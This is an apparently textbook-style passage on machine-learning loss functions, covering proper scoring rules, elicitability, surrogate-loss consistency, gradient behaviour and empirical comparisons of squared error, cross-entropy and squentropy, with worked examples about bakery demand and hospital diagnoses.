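### Judging a prediction by a different loss

Many businesses measure errors in percentages. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) cites a 2007 survey in which 44% of respondents used the absolute percentage error and only 9% used squared error. The absolute percentage error divides the size of the error by the label, so errors on busy days count for less. For the five Mondays, this makes 2 the best prediction. Dividing by the prediction instead makes 13 the best, because a high prediction means each error is divided by a larger number.

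Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price to show the consequences. One forecaster knew each day's true distribution and predicted its mean. An optimist predicted 5 every day, and a pessimist predicted 0.05.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error divided by label | Error divided by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the distribution, predicts the mean | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
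| Always predicts 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Always predicts 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Knows the distribution, predicts the minimiser for each loss | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The forecaster who predicted the mean beat both constant forecasts only under squared error. Her knowledge was sound, but predicting the median minimises expected absolute error, and the median price was 0.455 times the mean. When the informed forecaster could adapt the prediction to each loss, as in the last row, no one did better.

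Gneiting concludes that anyone requesting a forecast should either announce the loss in advance or name the quantity they want, such as the mean, and score the forecast with a loss for which that quantity is the best prediction. The same applies to a trained model. A model trained on squared error but judged by absolute error can score worse than a constant prediction, even if it estimates every mean perfectly.

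### Probabilities and scores for two classes

Suppose now that the label is a class, and that 70% of patients with a certain set of measurements are ill. The model states a probability $q$ of illness. The expected cross-entropy is

$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1 - q)$$

and its derivative, $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1 - q)$, is zero at $q = 0.7$. Squared error compares $q$ with a label of 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. Its best prediction is the mean of the labels, which is also 0.7. Absolute error has an expected value of $0.7(1 - q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$, which keeps falling until $q = 1$. It therefore gives a probability of 1 to an illness that 30% of these patients do not have. This is the median again, since the middle label in such a group is 1.

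A model can also return a raw score $s$, with labels of $+1$ and $-1$. The score that minimises expected squared error is then the mean label, $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. For logistic loss, which is cross-entropy written in terms of the score, the best score is the one that corresponds to a probability of 0.7, $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Between $-1$ and $1$, the expected hinge loss is $0.7(1 - s) + 0.3(1 + s) = 1 - 0.4s$, which falls as $s$ rises. Above 1, the loss on the ill patients stays at zero while the loss on the healthy ones grows, so the best score is $+1$.

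*Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives general formulas for the best score under each loss. If the true probability of the positive class is $\eta$, the best score is $2\eta - 1$ for squared error, $\log(\eta/(1 - \eta))$ for logistic loss and the sign of $2\eta - 1$ for hinge loss.

| True probability of illness | Squared error | Logistic loss | Hinge |
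|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.998 | −6.91 | −1 |
| 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.20 | −1 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.04 | +1 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.85 | +1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.60 | +1 |

Inverting the formula recovers the probability from the first two scores. The best hinge score shows only which class is more likely. The hospital with the cheap blood test should test a patient with a 10% risk but not one with a 0.1% risk, yet both have a hinge score of $-1$. The engineer could count each missed illness 50 times during training, which would move the point where the score changes sign from a probability of 0.5 to the hospital's threshold of $1/51$. The hospital that operates would then need a second model, trained with a different weighting.

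Hu and colleagues regard squared error as the natural choice when the probabilities matter, partly because the best logistic score goes to infinity as the true probability approaches 0 or 1. But squared error does not keep an imperfectly trained model's scores between $-1$ and $1$, and a score of 1.2 would convert to an impossible probability of 1.1.

### Proper scoring rules

A loss on stated probabilities is a proper scoring rule if no forecast has a smaller expected loss than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a larger one. In symbols, with $p$ the true distribution and $q$ the stated one,

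$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p}\,S(p, Y) \le \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p}\,S(q, Y) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q$$

Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster minimises her expected loss only by reporting what she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state the condition for rewards instead of losses, so their inequality is reversed. The idea comes from the study of human forecasters. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), statisticians developed it in the 1970s into a systematic way to assess probability forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

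For squared error with two outcomes, the proof takes one line. If the event has probability $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected loss is

$$p(1 - q)^2 + (1 - p)q^2 = p(1 - p) + (q - p)^2$$

The first term does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when $q = p$, so squared error is strictly proper. In the example with $p = 0.7$, the honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.21 and a forecast of 0.9 has one of 0.25. Forecasters call this loss the Brier score, after Brier's 1950 proposal. (His version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the numbers.)

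The first term, $p(1 - p)$, is a curve that bends downwards. Its tangent at $q$ has height $(1 - q)^2$ at $p = 1$, which is the loss if the event happens, and $q^2$ at $p = 0$, which is the loss if it does not. In between, the tangent's height is the expected loss of forecasting $q$. The tangent lies above the curve everywhere except at $q$, so forecasting any $q$ other than $p$ has a larger expected loss than forecasting $p$. Any other curve that bends downwards gives a strictly proper rule in the same way. The entropy curve, $-p\log p - (1 - p)\log(1 - p)$, gives cross-entropy.

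Absolute error on probabilities is not proper, since the forecast that minimises it for a 70% risk is 1. The Baikal loss is not proper either, since its best forecast for an event that is certain to happen is 0.707. The 0-1 loss is proper, but not strictly. When the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has the same expected loss as any other forecast above 0.5, because they all lead to the same predicted class.

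Even a strictly proper loss does not guarantee accurate probabilities, because a model can overfit. If every training input is different and has a single label, a flexible network can lower its training loss by moving every probability towards 0 or 1, even where the true probability is 0.7.

### Two ways to penalise a confident mistake

Cross-entropy and squared error have the same best forecast, but they penalise errors very differently.

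| Probability given to the outcome that occurred | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.998 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 |

When an event happens, squared error penalises a forecaster who called it impossible only slightly more than one who gave it a 1% chance. Cross-entropy gives the first forecaster an infinite loss for that event, so her average loss is also infinite, however good her other forecasts were.

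The difference is even larger in the slopes that training uses. If a logistic function converts the score into a probability, and the correct class gets 0.01, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is 0.99 in magnitude for cross-entropy and 0.02 for squared error. Squared error therefore does little to change a confident prediction that contradicts the label, which is a disadvantage if the label is right and an advantage if it is wrong.

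The difference also affects decisions. Suppose the hospital acts if $q$ exceeds a threshold $c$, with a loss of $c$ for a false alarm and $1 - c$ for a miss. Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild conditions, a proper scoring rule for two outcomes amounts to a weighted sum of the losses from such decisions over all thresholds. Gneiting and Raftery report that squared error weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives threshold $c$ a weight of $1/(c(1 - c))$. This weight is 4 at a threshold of one half and about 52 at $1/51$, the threshold for the blood test. Cross-entropy therefore puts far more emphasis on decisions about rare events than squared error does.

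Every strictly proper loss has its lowest expected value at the true probability, but two such losses can rank wrong forecasts differently. If a patient's true risk is 3%, and one model states 0.1% while another states 8%, the first model is better under squared error and the second is better under cross-entropy. The first model's expected squared error is 0.0008 above the minimum, compared with 0.0025 for the second. Its expected cross-entropy is 0.073 above the minimum, compared with 0.022 for the second. A hospital with a 2% threshold should order the blood test for this patient, but would do so only if it used the second model's forecast.

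### The loss as a noise model

Textbooks often justify a loss in another way, by treating it as a statement about how the labels arise. Suppose that each label is the model's prediction plus random noise, and that the noise follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. The negative logarithm of the probability density of a label $y$ is then

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = \frac{(y - f(x))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\big(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\big)$$

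With $\sigma$ fixed, only the squared error depends on the prediction. If the examples are independent, their densities multiply and the negative logarithms add. Maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, therefore minimises the sum of squared errors.

In 1774 Laplace proposed a distribution in which an error $r$ has density $e^{-|r|/b}/(2b)$, where $b$ sets the scale. Maximum likelihood with this noise minimises the absolute error. Large errors are less likely under the normal distribution than under the Laplace distribution. At four standard deviations, the normal density is about 1/3,000 of its peak and the Laplace density about 1/290. A curve fitted under normal noise therefore moves a long way to reduce such an error. For two classes, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the observed class is cross-entropy, so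 maximum likelihood minimises cross-entropy.

*DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (Berzal, 2025) treats choosing a loss as equivalent to assuming a distribution for the data, and warns that the estimates will be inaccurate if the distribution fits badly. The equivalence is useful for designing a loss. For counts such as the number of cakes, an engineer might assume a Poisson distribution and obtain the loss $f - y\log f$, plus a term that does not depend on $f$. But the equivalence is too strong as a general claim, for three reasons.

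A loss can have the right minimiser even if the noise model behind it is false. The values for the five Mondays are far from normally distributed, but squared error is still minimised by their mean, 5. The Poisson loss also gives 5, since its derivative, $1 - \mathbb{E}Y/f$, is zero when $f = \mathbb{E}Y$. Savage described the whole family of losses that are minimised by the mean in 1971. A bad noise model can still make the estimate of the mean less precise when there are few examples.

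Some losses, such as the hinge loss, do not come from a distribution over the labels. If the hinge loss were a negative log-probability, the sum of $e^{-L}$ over the two labels would be the same at every score, but it is 0.74 at a score of 0 and 1.14 at a score of 1.

Third, even a correct noise model describes only how the labels vary, not what errors cost. In Gneiting's decision-theoretic setting, a loss is a "monetary or societal cost" of acting on a prediction. If demand for cakes really did follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 4, maximum likelihood would be a good way to estimate the mean, but a bakery for which each missing cake costs nine times as much as each unsold one should still prepare for the 0.9 quantile, about 10 cakes.

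To take account of both, the bakery can fit a full distribution and then choose the number of cakes with the lowest expected cost, or it can train directly on the quantile loss. The first method lets it reuse the model when prices change, but the number it chooses depends on the shape assumed for the distribution. A normal distribution with the mean and variance of the five Mondays gives negative demand a probability of 11% and puts the 0.9 quantile at 10.3. Baking 10 cakes would cost the bakery an average of 11 euros, against 8 euros for baking 13. The second method makes no assumption about the shape, but the bakery has to retrain the model if the cost ratio changes. Gneiting and Raftery suggest a middle course, in which the engineer fits the distribution with whichever strictly proper scoring rule suits the problem, maximum likelihood being only one option.

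### Quantities that are not the minimiser of any loss

Gneiting calls a quantity elicitable if there is a loss for which that quantity is the unique best prediction for every distribution under consideration. He credits the term to Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008) and the idea to Osband (1985). The mean and the quantiles are elicitable, but the variance is not. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) explains why, using Osband's condition that if two distributions have the same value of an elicitable quantity, any mixture of them must have that value too.

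No loss function has the variance as its unique best prediction. Suppose one machine always produces the label 0 and another always produces the label 10, so the labels from each have a variance of 0. If such a loss existed, predicting 0 would minimise the expected loss for each machine. Now suppose a fair coin toss decides which machine produces the label. The expected loss of any prediction is the average of its expected losses for the two machines, so predicting 0 still minimises it. But the variance is now 25, which contradicts the assumption that the variance is the best prediction.

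A model with two outputs can still provide the variance. One output is trained to predict the mean of the label and the other the mean of the squared label, both with squared error. For the five Mondays these are 5 and 42.2, so the variance is $42.2 - 5^2 = 17.2$. The number of such outputs needed is called the elicitation complexity, which is 2 for the variance. If the outputs are imperfect, the subtraction can give a negative variance, so training on the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution with an adjustable scale is often safer. For the five Mondays, this loss is lowest at a mean of 5 and a scale of $\sqrt{17.2} = 4.15$.

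Whether a loss can elicit the variance also depends on which distributions are possible. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes that the variance fails to be elicitable only for "reasonably" rich classes of distributions. If the mean is known to be zero, for example, the variance is the mean of the squared label, so squared error on the squared labels elicits it.

These results matter in banking, where regulators use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Gneiting proved that it is not elicitable, which left no obvious way to compare two banks' forecasts of it. Fissler and Ziegel solved this problem in 2016, as Frongillo and Waggoner describe in their 2024 survey, *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*. Expected shortfall becomes elicitable when the forecaster also reports the quantile at which the worst cases begin.

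The mode has no such remedy in general. With a limited set of labels, such as classes or whole numbers of cakes, the 0-1 loss elicits the most likely one. With a continuous quantity such as a temperature, an exact match almost never happens, so every prediction has an expected 0-1 loss of 1. Gneiting left open whether some other loss would work. Heinrich-Mertsching (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, recalls the 2014 proof that none does if the true distribution can have any density, even though the mode satisfies Osband's condition. According to *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018), no finite number of additional outputs is enough either, at least for the well-behaved kinds of output that the proof covers. An engineer can instead count a prediction as correct if it falls within a distance $c$ of the label. The best prediction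 is then the midpoint of the interval of width $2c$ that contains the most probability. This midpoint approaches the mode as $c$ shrinks, but fewer examples fall inside the interval, so someone has to decide how small to make $c$.

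## Substitutes for the error rate, and what changes when they are swapped

Engineers who train a classifier on a surrogate loss expect its error rate to fall as the loss falls. For most common surrogates, they are right if the model is flexible enough. A less flexible model can minimise the surrogate and still make avoidable errors.

### Training when the error rate has no slope

Suppose a clinic measures the amount $x$ of a substance in the blood of four patients. Two healthy patients have $x = 0$, and two ill patients have $x = 1$ and $x = 7$. The model gives each patient a score $s = wx + b$ and predicts illness if the score is positive. At $w = 1$ and $b = -2$, the scores are −2, −2, −1 and 5, so the model misses the ill patient with $x = 1$ and the error rate is 25%. Raising or lowering $b$ by 0.1 leaves the error rate at 25%. The slope of the error rate is therefore zero at this point,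 and gradient descent would not change $b$.

The hinge loss does have a slope here. The loss is zero for the three patients the model gets right, whose margins are all at least 1, and 2 for the missed patient, whose margin is −1. Raising $w$ or $b$ by a small amount lowers the missed patient's loss by the same amount, so the gradient averaged over the four patients is −1/4 for each parameter. With a learning rate of 1, every step adds 0.25 to both parameters and 0.5 to the missed patient's score. After three steps, the model classifies all four patients correctly. After four, at $w = 2$ and $b = -1$, the hinge loss is zero and training stops.

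With a single input, the engineer could also minimise the error rate directly by trying a threshold between each pair of neighbouring patients. With many inputs, there are too many ways to divide the patients to try each one. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, describe direct minimisation as computationally intractable for many kinds of classifier. They study convex surrogates, which are replacement losses whose graphs never rise above the straight line between two of their points. If the score depends linearly on the parameters, as it does here, the average of a convex loss is convex too, and gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. Neural networks lack this advantage because their scores are not linear in the weights, but engineers still train them with the same losses.

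### When a low surrogate risk means few errors

A surrogate is consistent if driving its risk to the minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum. Bartlett and colleagues showed that a convex loss $\phi(m)$ that depends only on the margin $m = sy$ is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at $m = 0$ and its slope there is negative.

To see why, take a group of patients with identical measurements, of whom a fraction $\eta$ are ill. The expected loss of giving them the score $s$ is

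$$C_\eta(s) = \eta\,\phi(s) + (1 - \eta)\,\phi(-s)$$

and its slope at $s = 0$ is $(2\eta - 1)\,\phi'(0)$. If most of these patients are ill, $2\eta - 1$ is positive. With $\phi'(0)$ negative, the expected loss is falling at zero, and a convex curve that is falling at zero can only reach its minimum at a positive score. If most are healthy, the same argument gives a negative score. Either way the score has the sign of the more common class, which is all the error rate depends on.

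Hinge, logistic and squared error have slopes of −1, −1/2 and −2 at a margin of zero, so all three pass the test. Squared error passes even though it penalises correct predictions with margins above 1. Its loss at margin $m$ is $(1 - m)^2$, so a wrong prediction with a margin of −1 and a correct one with a margin of 3 both have a loss of 4.

The hinge loss would fail as a substitute for the error rate if its corner were at a margin of 0 instead of 1. The loss would then be $\max(0, -m)$, which has a slope of −1 below zero and 0 above it. A score of zero would have no loss for any patient, whatever the risk of illness, so a model could come arbitrarily close to the minimum with tiny scores of the wrong sign. Making the loss strictly decreasing is not enough to fix this. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to $e^{-2m}$ for negative margins and $e^{-m}$ for positive ones.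 This loss is strictly decreasing and strictly convex, but because of the kink at zero, the best score is exactly 0 for every risk between 1/3 and 2/3.

A non-convex loss can be consistent. In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank (2025) considers continuous losses that never increase with the margin and approach zero as the margin grows. Frank proves that such a loss is consistent if and only if, whenever one class is more likely than the other, the lowest expected loss is below $\phi(0)$, the loss at a score of zero. This result assumes that nobody alters the inputs. If someone can alter them, no convex loss is consistent for every data distribution.

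### How many errors a given excess allows

Training never reaches the minimum exactly, so it is useful to know how many extra errors a small shortfall can cause. Let $R(f)$ be the error rate of a classifier $f$ and $R^*$ the lowest error rate any classifier could have. Let $R_\phi(f)$ and $R_\phi^*$ be the same quantities for the surrogate. Bartlett and colleagues proved that

$$\psi\big(R(f) - R^*\big) \le R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*$$

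where the function $\psi$ depends on the loss. For a consistent convex loss, $\psi(\theta)$ is $\phi(0)$ minus the lowest expected loss at a risk of $(1 + \theta)/2$. The last two columns show the most extra errors that an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 or 0.0001 allows.

| Loss | $\psi(\theta)$ | Cap at excess 0.01 | Cap at excess 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\theta$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Squared error | $\theta^2$ | 0.10 | 0.01 |
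| Logistic (cross-entropy) | about $\theta^2/2$ | 0.14 | 0.014 |

The difference comes from patients who are almost as likely to be healthy as ill. Suppose 55% of a group are ill. A model that calls them all ill is wrong 45% of the time, and one that calls them all healthy is wrong 55% of the time, so the second makes 0.10 more errors per patient. Under squared error, the best score is 0.1, and a score just below zero raises the expected loss by only $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Under the hinge loss, the best score is 1, and a score just below zero raises the expected loss from 0.9 to 1.0, which matches the 0.10 increase in the error rate.

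The columns don't rank the losses at equal effort, because 0.01 of hinge loss and 0.01 of squared error are not equally hard to reach, and multiplying a loss by 10 would change its row. The shape of $\psi$ matters more. Halving the cap requires half the excess hinge loss but a quarter of the excess squared error. Frongillo and Waggoner proved in 2021 that this square-root relation is the best possible for a broad class of smoothly curved convex losses, while consistent losses made of straight pieces, such as the hinge, have a linear one.

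The caps are also worst cases. If every patient's risk is below 0.1 or above 0.9, misclassifying a group adds at least 0.8 to its error rate and at least $0.8^2 = 0.64$ to its squared error. If the excess squared error is 0.01, the excess error rate is then at most 0.0125, rather than 0.10. Many classification problems are closer to this case than to the worst one, because the right answer is clear to a person for most inputs.

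The better guarantee for the hinge loss has not led to better accuracy. Ryan Rifkin compared hinge loss and squared error across many problems in his 2002 thesis and found them essentially equivalent, according to *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020).

### Models that are not flexible enough

All these guarantees compare the model with the best of all possible functions. They can fail when the model must come from a smaller set, such as straight lines, because the line that minimises the surrogate loss may not be the one that makes the fewest errors.

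For the four patients, the line with the smallest average squared error has $w = 0.235$ and $b = -0.471$, so the score changes sign at $x = 2$. It misclassifies the ill patient with $x = 1$, although any threshold between 0 and 1 would classify everyone correctly. This happens because of the patient with $x = 7$. The line $2x - 1$ gives the other three patients their ideal scores, but it gives this one a score of 13 instead of 1, which has the correct sign but a squared error of 144. A model that could set each score freely could give all four patients their ideal scores, so minimising squared error would lead to no misclassifications.

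Hypothesis-set consistency, or *H*-consistency, takes the restriction into account by comparing a model only with others from the same hypothesis set *H*, the set of functions that type of model can represent. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) develops bounds of this type for linear models, small neural networks and problems with many classes. Like the earlier bound, they limit the excess error rate for a given excess surrogate risk, but both excesses are relative to the best model in the set.

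The bounds include a correction called the minimizability gap, which measures how much loss is added because one function has to fit all inputs. For each of the four patients alone, some line has a squared error of zero. No line achieves that for all four together, and the best average is 0.529, so the gap is 0.529. The bound therefore guarantees only that the best line under squared error has an error rate of at most $\sqrt{0.529} = 0.73$. The line $2x - 1$ has zero hinge loss for all four patients, so the gap for the hinge loss is zero. This gives an engineer who has to use a line a reason to prefer the hinge loss here, which the older theory does not.

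Limits on the scores also affect the bound. If a model can only return scores between −0.5 and 0.5, the best hinge score for the patients with a 55% risk is 0.5, where the expected loss is 0.95. A score just below zero raises the loss by 0.05 instead of 0.10, so an excess loss of 0.01 now allows the error rate to rise by 0.02. When the model can give any score to any single input, the new bound reduces to the old one, and the gap only shows where the excess loss comes from.

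A loss that is consistent for all functions does not always perform best. Zhong describes experiments by Long and Servedio (2013) in which certain losses that were consistent only for the restricted model class did significantly better than one that was consistent for all functions. There are also some multiclass losses for which no useful bound exists.

### How strongly each loss moves a wrong score

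Cross-entropy does much more than squared error to correct a confident mistake, even though both have the same best prediction. The derivatives show why. Suppose the label is 1 and a sigmoid function turns the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. The slope of $p$ with respect to $s$ is $p(1 - p)$, which is tiny when $p$ is near 0 or 1. Cross-entropy has a slope of $-1/p$ with respect to $p$, so the chain rule gives

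$$-\frac{1}{p} \times p(1 - p) = -(1 - p)$$

and the factor $p$ cancels. For the squared error $(p - 1)^2$, it does not:

$$2(p - 1) \times p(1 - p) = -2p(1 - p)^2$$

The table gives the push on the score, which is minus the slope. A positive push raises the score. The last column applies squared error directly to the score, with a target of 1 and no sigmoid. (Some textbooks put a factor of one half in front of the squared error, which halves its pushes.)

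| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Squared error on the probability | Squared error on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 15.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | −7.2 |

Cross-entropy and squared error on the probability differ less in the time they take to correct a confident mistake than in their initial gradients, because squared error speeds up as the correct class's probability rises. If gradient descent adjusts the score directly in very small steps, raising that probability from 0.01 to 0.5 requires the learning rate times the number of steps to reach 5.6 for cross-entropy and 58 for squared error. Starting from 0.001, the figures are 7.9 and 511.

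The tutorial *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) gives these vanishing gradients as the reason to prefer cross-entropy for classification. In *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse the effect when there are very many classes of unequal frequency, as when a language model predicts the next word. They study a linear model with softmax outputs, trained by idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under cross-entropy, the model learns the most frequent classes first, and a class that is 100 times rarer takes about 100 times as long to learn.

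Squared error on the softmax probabilities produces a similar order, but every phase takes longer. Once the model has learned all the classes, the remaining risk falls in proportion to $1/t$ under cross-entropy and $1/\sqrt{t}$ under squared error, where $t$ is the training time. Reducing the risk tenfold therefore takes 10 times as long under cross-entropy and 100 times as long under squared error. These rates apply to data without noise within the classes.

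Squared error on the raw score, by contrast, moves badly wrong scores more strongly than cross-entropy does. Its weakness is that it also penalises confident, correct scores. For example, it pushes a correct score that corresponds to a probability of 0.99 back down towards a raw score of 1.

### Why cross-entropy keeps enlarging the weights

The push from cross-entropy, $1 - p$, never reaches zero. If a linear model classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its weights doubles every margin and lowers every loss. The lines $2x - 1$, $4x - 2$ and $20x - 10$ give the four patients the same diagnoses, but their average cross-entropies are 0.235, 0.095 and 0.00003. No finite weights minimise the loss, so without a penalty, the weights grow for as long as training continues.

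The weights grow slowly, however. If a model has one weight $w$ that starts at zero, and every example has a margin of $w$, gradient descent with very small steps gives $w + e^w = t + 1$, where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. The weight is 4.57 at $t = 100$ and 9.21 at $t = 10{,}000$, so each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 to it.

As the weights grow, their proportions settle. At large margins, the cross-entropy of an example is close to $e^{-m}$, so an example with a margin of 3 has about 55 times the loss of one with a margin of 7. If the weights grow tenfold, the margins become 30 and 70, and the ratio rises to about $2 \times 10^{17}$. Nearly all of the gradient then comes from the examples closest to the boundary. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that if a linear model's training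 data can be separated without error, the direction of its weights converges to the maximum-margin solution. This solution makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given overall size.

For the four patients, this puts the boundary at $x = 0.5$, halfway between the healthy patients and the nearest ill one. The ill patient with $x = 7$, who pulled the squared-error boundary to 2, has almost no influence. The direction also converges very slowly. When training starts from zero weights, the boundary is still at about 0.51 at $t = 10{,}000$.

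According to Soudry and colleagues, this slow convergence can help explain why continuing to train is useful after the training error has reached zero, even if the validation loss is rising. The loss can rise because a validation example on the wrong side of the boundary gets a more negative margin as the weights grow. If its margin is $-w/2$ in the one-weight case, its cross-entropy rises from 2.4 at $t = 100$ to 4.6 at $t = 10{,}000$, though it was misclassified all along. A rising validation loss can therefore reflect growing confidence without any new mistakes. The 2022 survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* connects the result to accuracy on new data, since standard theory guarantees that classifiers with large margins generalise well.

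On separable data, the choice among classifiers with no training errors depends on how fast the loss falls at large margins, whereas consistency concerns its slope at a margin of zero. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction for a wide family of losses that fall faster than any power of the margin, even in linear networks with several layers, but not for losses with heavier tails. If the loss at margin $m$ falls like $1/m$, an example with twice the margin always has half the loss, however large the weights become, so distant examples keep some influence on the direction.

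If no line separates the data, the weights usually stay bounded. According to *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019), gradient descent converges to a single finite minimum when the average logistic loss is strongly convex. Squared error on the scores has finite minimisers whether or not the data are separable.

The proof does not cover deep networks in general, and Soudry and colleagues extend it only to training one layer of weights in a restricted setting. The difference between losses can also disappear in models with very many parameters. Hui and Belkin cite a 2021 proof by Muthukumar and colleagues that minimising hinge loss and squared error gives the same classifier in some of these cases. This happens when the maximum-margin solution gives every training example the same margin, because minimising squared error also pushes the margins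 towards being equal.

### Swapping losses in practice

Hui and Belkin found that squared error did as well as cross-entropy or better on 22 of 28 classification tasks in language, speech and vision, although the argument about vanishing gradients suggests it should do badly. They tested ten kinds of network, using architectures and settings that other researchers had tuned for cross-entropy. They trained each network with each loss from five random starting points and compared the average results on test data.

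The experiments with squared error required three changes to training: a higher learning rate, no softmax layer, and a rescaled loss for tasks with 42 or more classes. The softmax layer slowed training by causing vanishing gradients, so the loss was applied to the raw scores instead. Rescaling was needed because most targets are zero when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, a network that outputs zero for every class has an average squared error of only 0.001. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the rescaled loss used a target of 30 instead of 1 for the correct class and gave its error 15 times the weight, which increases the loss of the all-zero output to 13.5.

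Three years later, Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023), in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, combined the two losses. Squentropy is the cross-entropy plus the average squared score of the wrong classes:

$$-\log p_y + \frac{1}{C - 1}\sum_{j \ne y} s_j^2$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $s_j$ is the score for class $j$. The extra term keeps the scores for the wrong classes near zero, whereas cross-entropy alone would let them fall indefinitely. Squentropy needs no rescaling and in most cases used the settings tuned for cross-entropy. It had the best or joint-best result on 24 of 34 tasks. The table shows some of the test accuracies, in percent.

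| Task and network | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Squentropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching sentences (MRPC), BERT | 82.1 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| Matching sentences (MRPC), LSTM+CNN | 69.4 | 73.2 | 70.5 |
| Predicting characters (text8), Transformer-XL | 72.8 | 73.2 | 71.5 |
| CIFAR-100 images, Wide ResNet | 76.7 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 76.2 | 76.3 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 77.0 | 74.6 | 76.4 |

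The counts of 22 and 24 make the differences look larger than they are. Five of the results counted in favour of squared error were exact ties. On all but three tasks in the 2020 comparison, the two losses gave results within one percentage point of each other. On one task, judging whether film reviews were positive, squared error won by 94.0% to 93.9%, but its results had a standard deviation of 0.28 across starting points. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that squentropy's gain on a single task is often not significant. Squentropy's results on 121 small tabular data sets are stronger evidence, because it beat cross-entropy on 94 of them.

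Tuning may have affected the comparison, since Dräger and Dunkelau's study showed that tuning two identical losses separately could put their results 8 points apart. In the 2020 comparison, most settings favoured cross-entropy, but squared error had its own learning rate and, for some tasks, two extra parameters. It is reasonable to conclude that squared error on raw scores is about as accurate as cross-entropy on these tasks, but not that it is better. The vanishing-gradient argument is right about squared error on probabilities, but it does not justify the general preference for cross-entropy. The experiments used networks such as BERT that are small by current standards, so they do not show whether the results hold for today's largest models.

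The losses differ more in the probabilities they produce. Hui and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Squentropy had a smaller gap than the other two losses on 26 of 32 tasks. On CIFAR-100, its gap was 10.9 points, compared with 17.9 for cross-entropy and 12.7 for rescaled squared error.

Some of the figures for squared error reflect how the researchers computed probabilities more than the loss itself. On MNIST, the network trained with squared error had an accuracy of 97.7% but a calibration error of 75 points. The researchers applied softmax to its scores, which it had been trained to output as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine. Even a network that fitted those targets perfectly would then have a confidence of only $e/(e + 9) = 0.23$ and appear hugely underconfident. Using the scores directly as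 probabilities would have removed most of the calibration error.

Squentropy's good calibration is also surprising because squentropy is not a proper scoring rule. For two classes and a true risk of 70%, the scores that minimise its expected value correspond to a probability of 57%. This underconfidence seems to offset the overconfidence that networks trained on cross-entropy tend to show, partly because their weights keep growing. The two errors are not guaranteed to cancel, so a hospital that relies on the probabilities should check their calibration on its own patients.

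### A target that squared error misses

In the experiments above, networks learned the task with either loss. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a regression problem in which the choice of loss decided whether a network learned anything useful. The paper compares squared error with the Huber loss, which is squared error for small differences and grows linearly for large ones, so its slope has a maximum.

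The inputs were lists of 200, 300 or 500 random numbers from a normal distribution, and the label depended on only the first two. It was $h(x_1) + h(x_2)$, where

$$h(z) = \frac{z^4 - 6z^2 + 3}{\sqrt{24}}$$

The labels had no noise, so the best prediction for each input was the same under both losses. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with four hidden units and measured how closely the weights of any unit lined up with $x_1$ or $x_2$, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. They repeated each run with ten random seeds.

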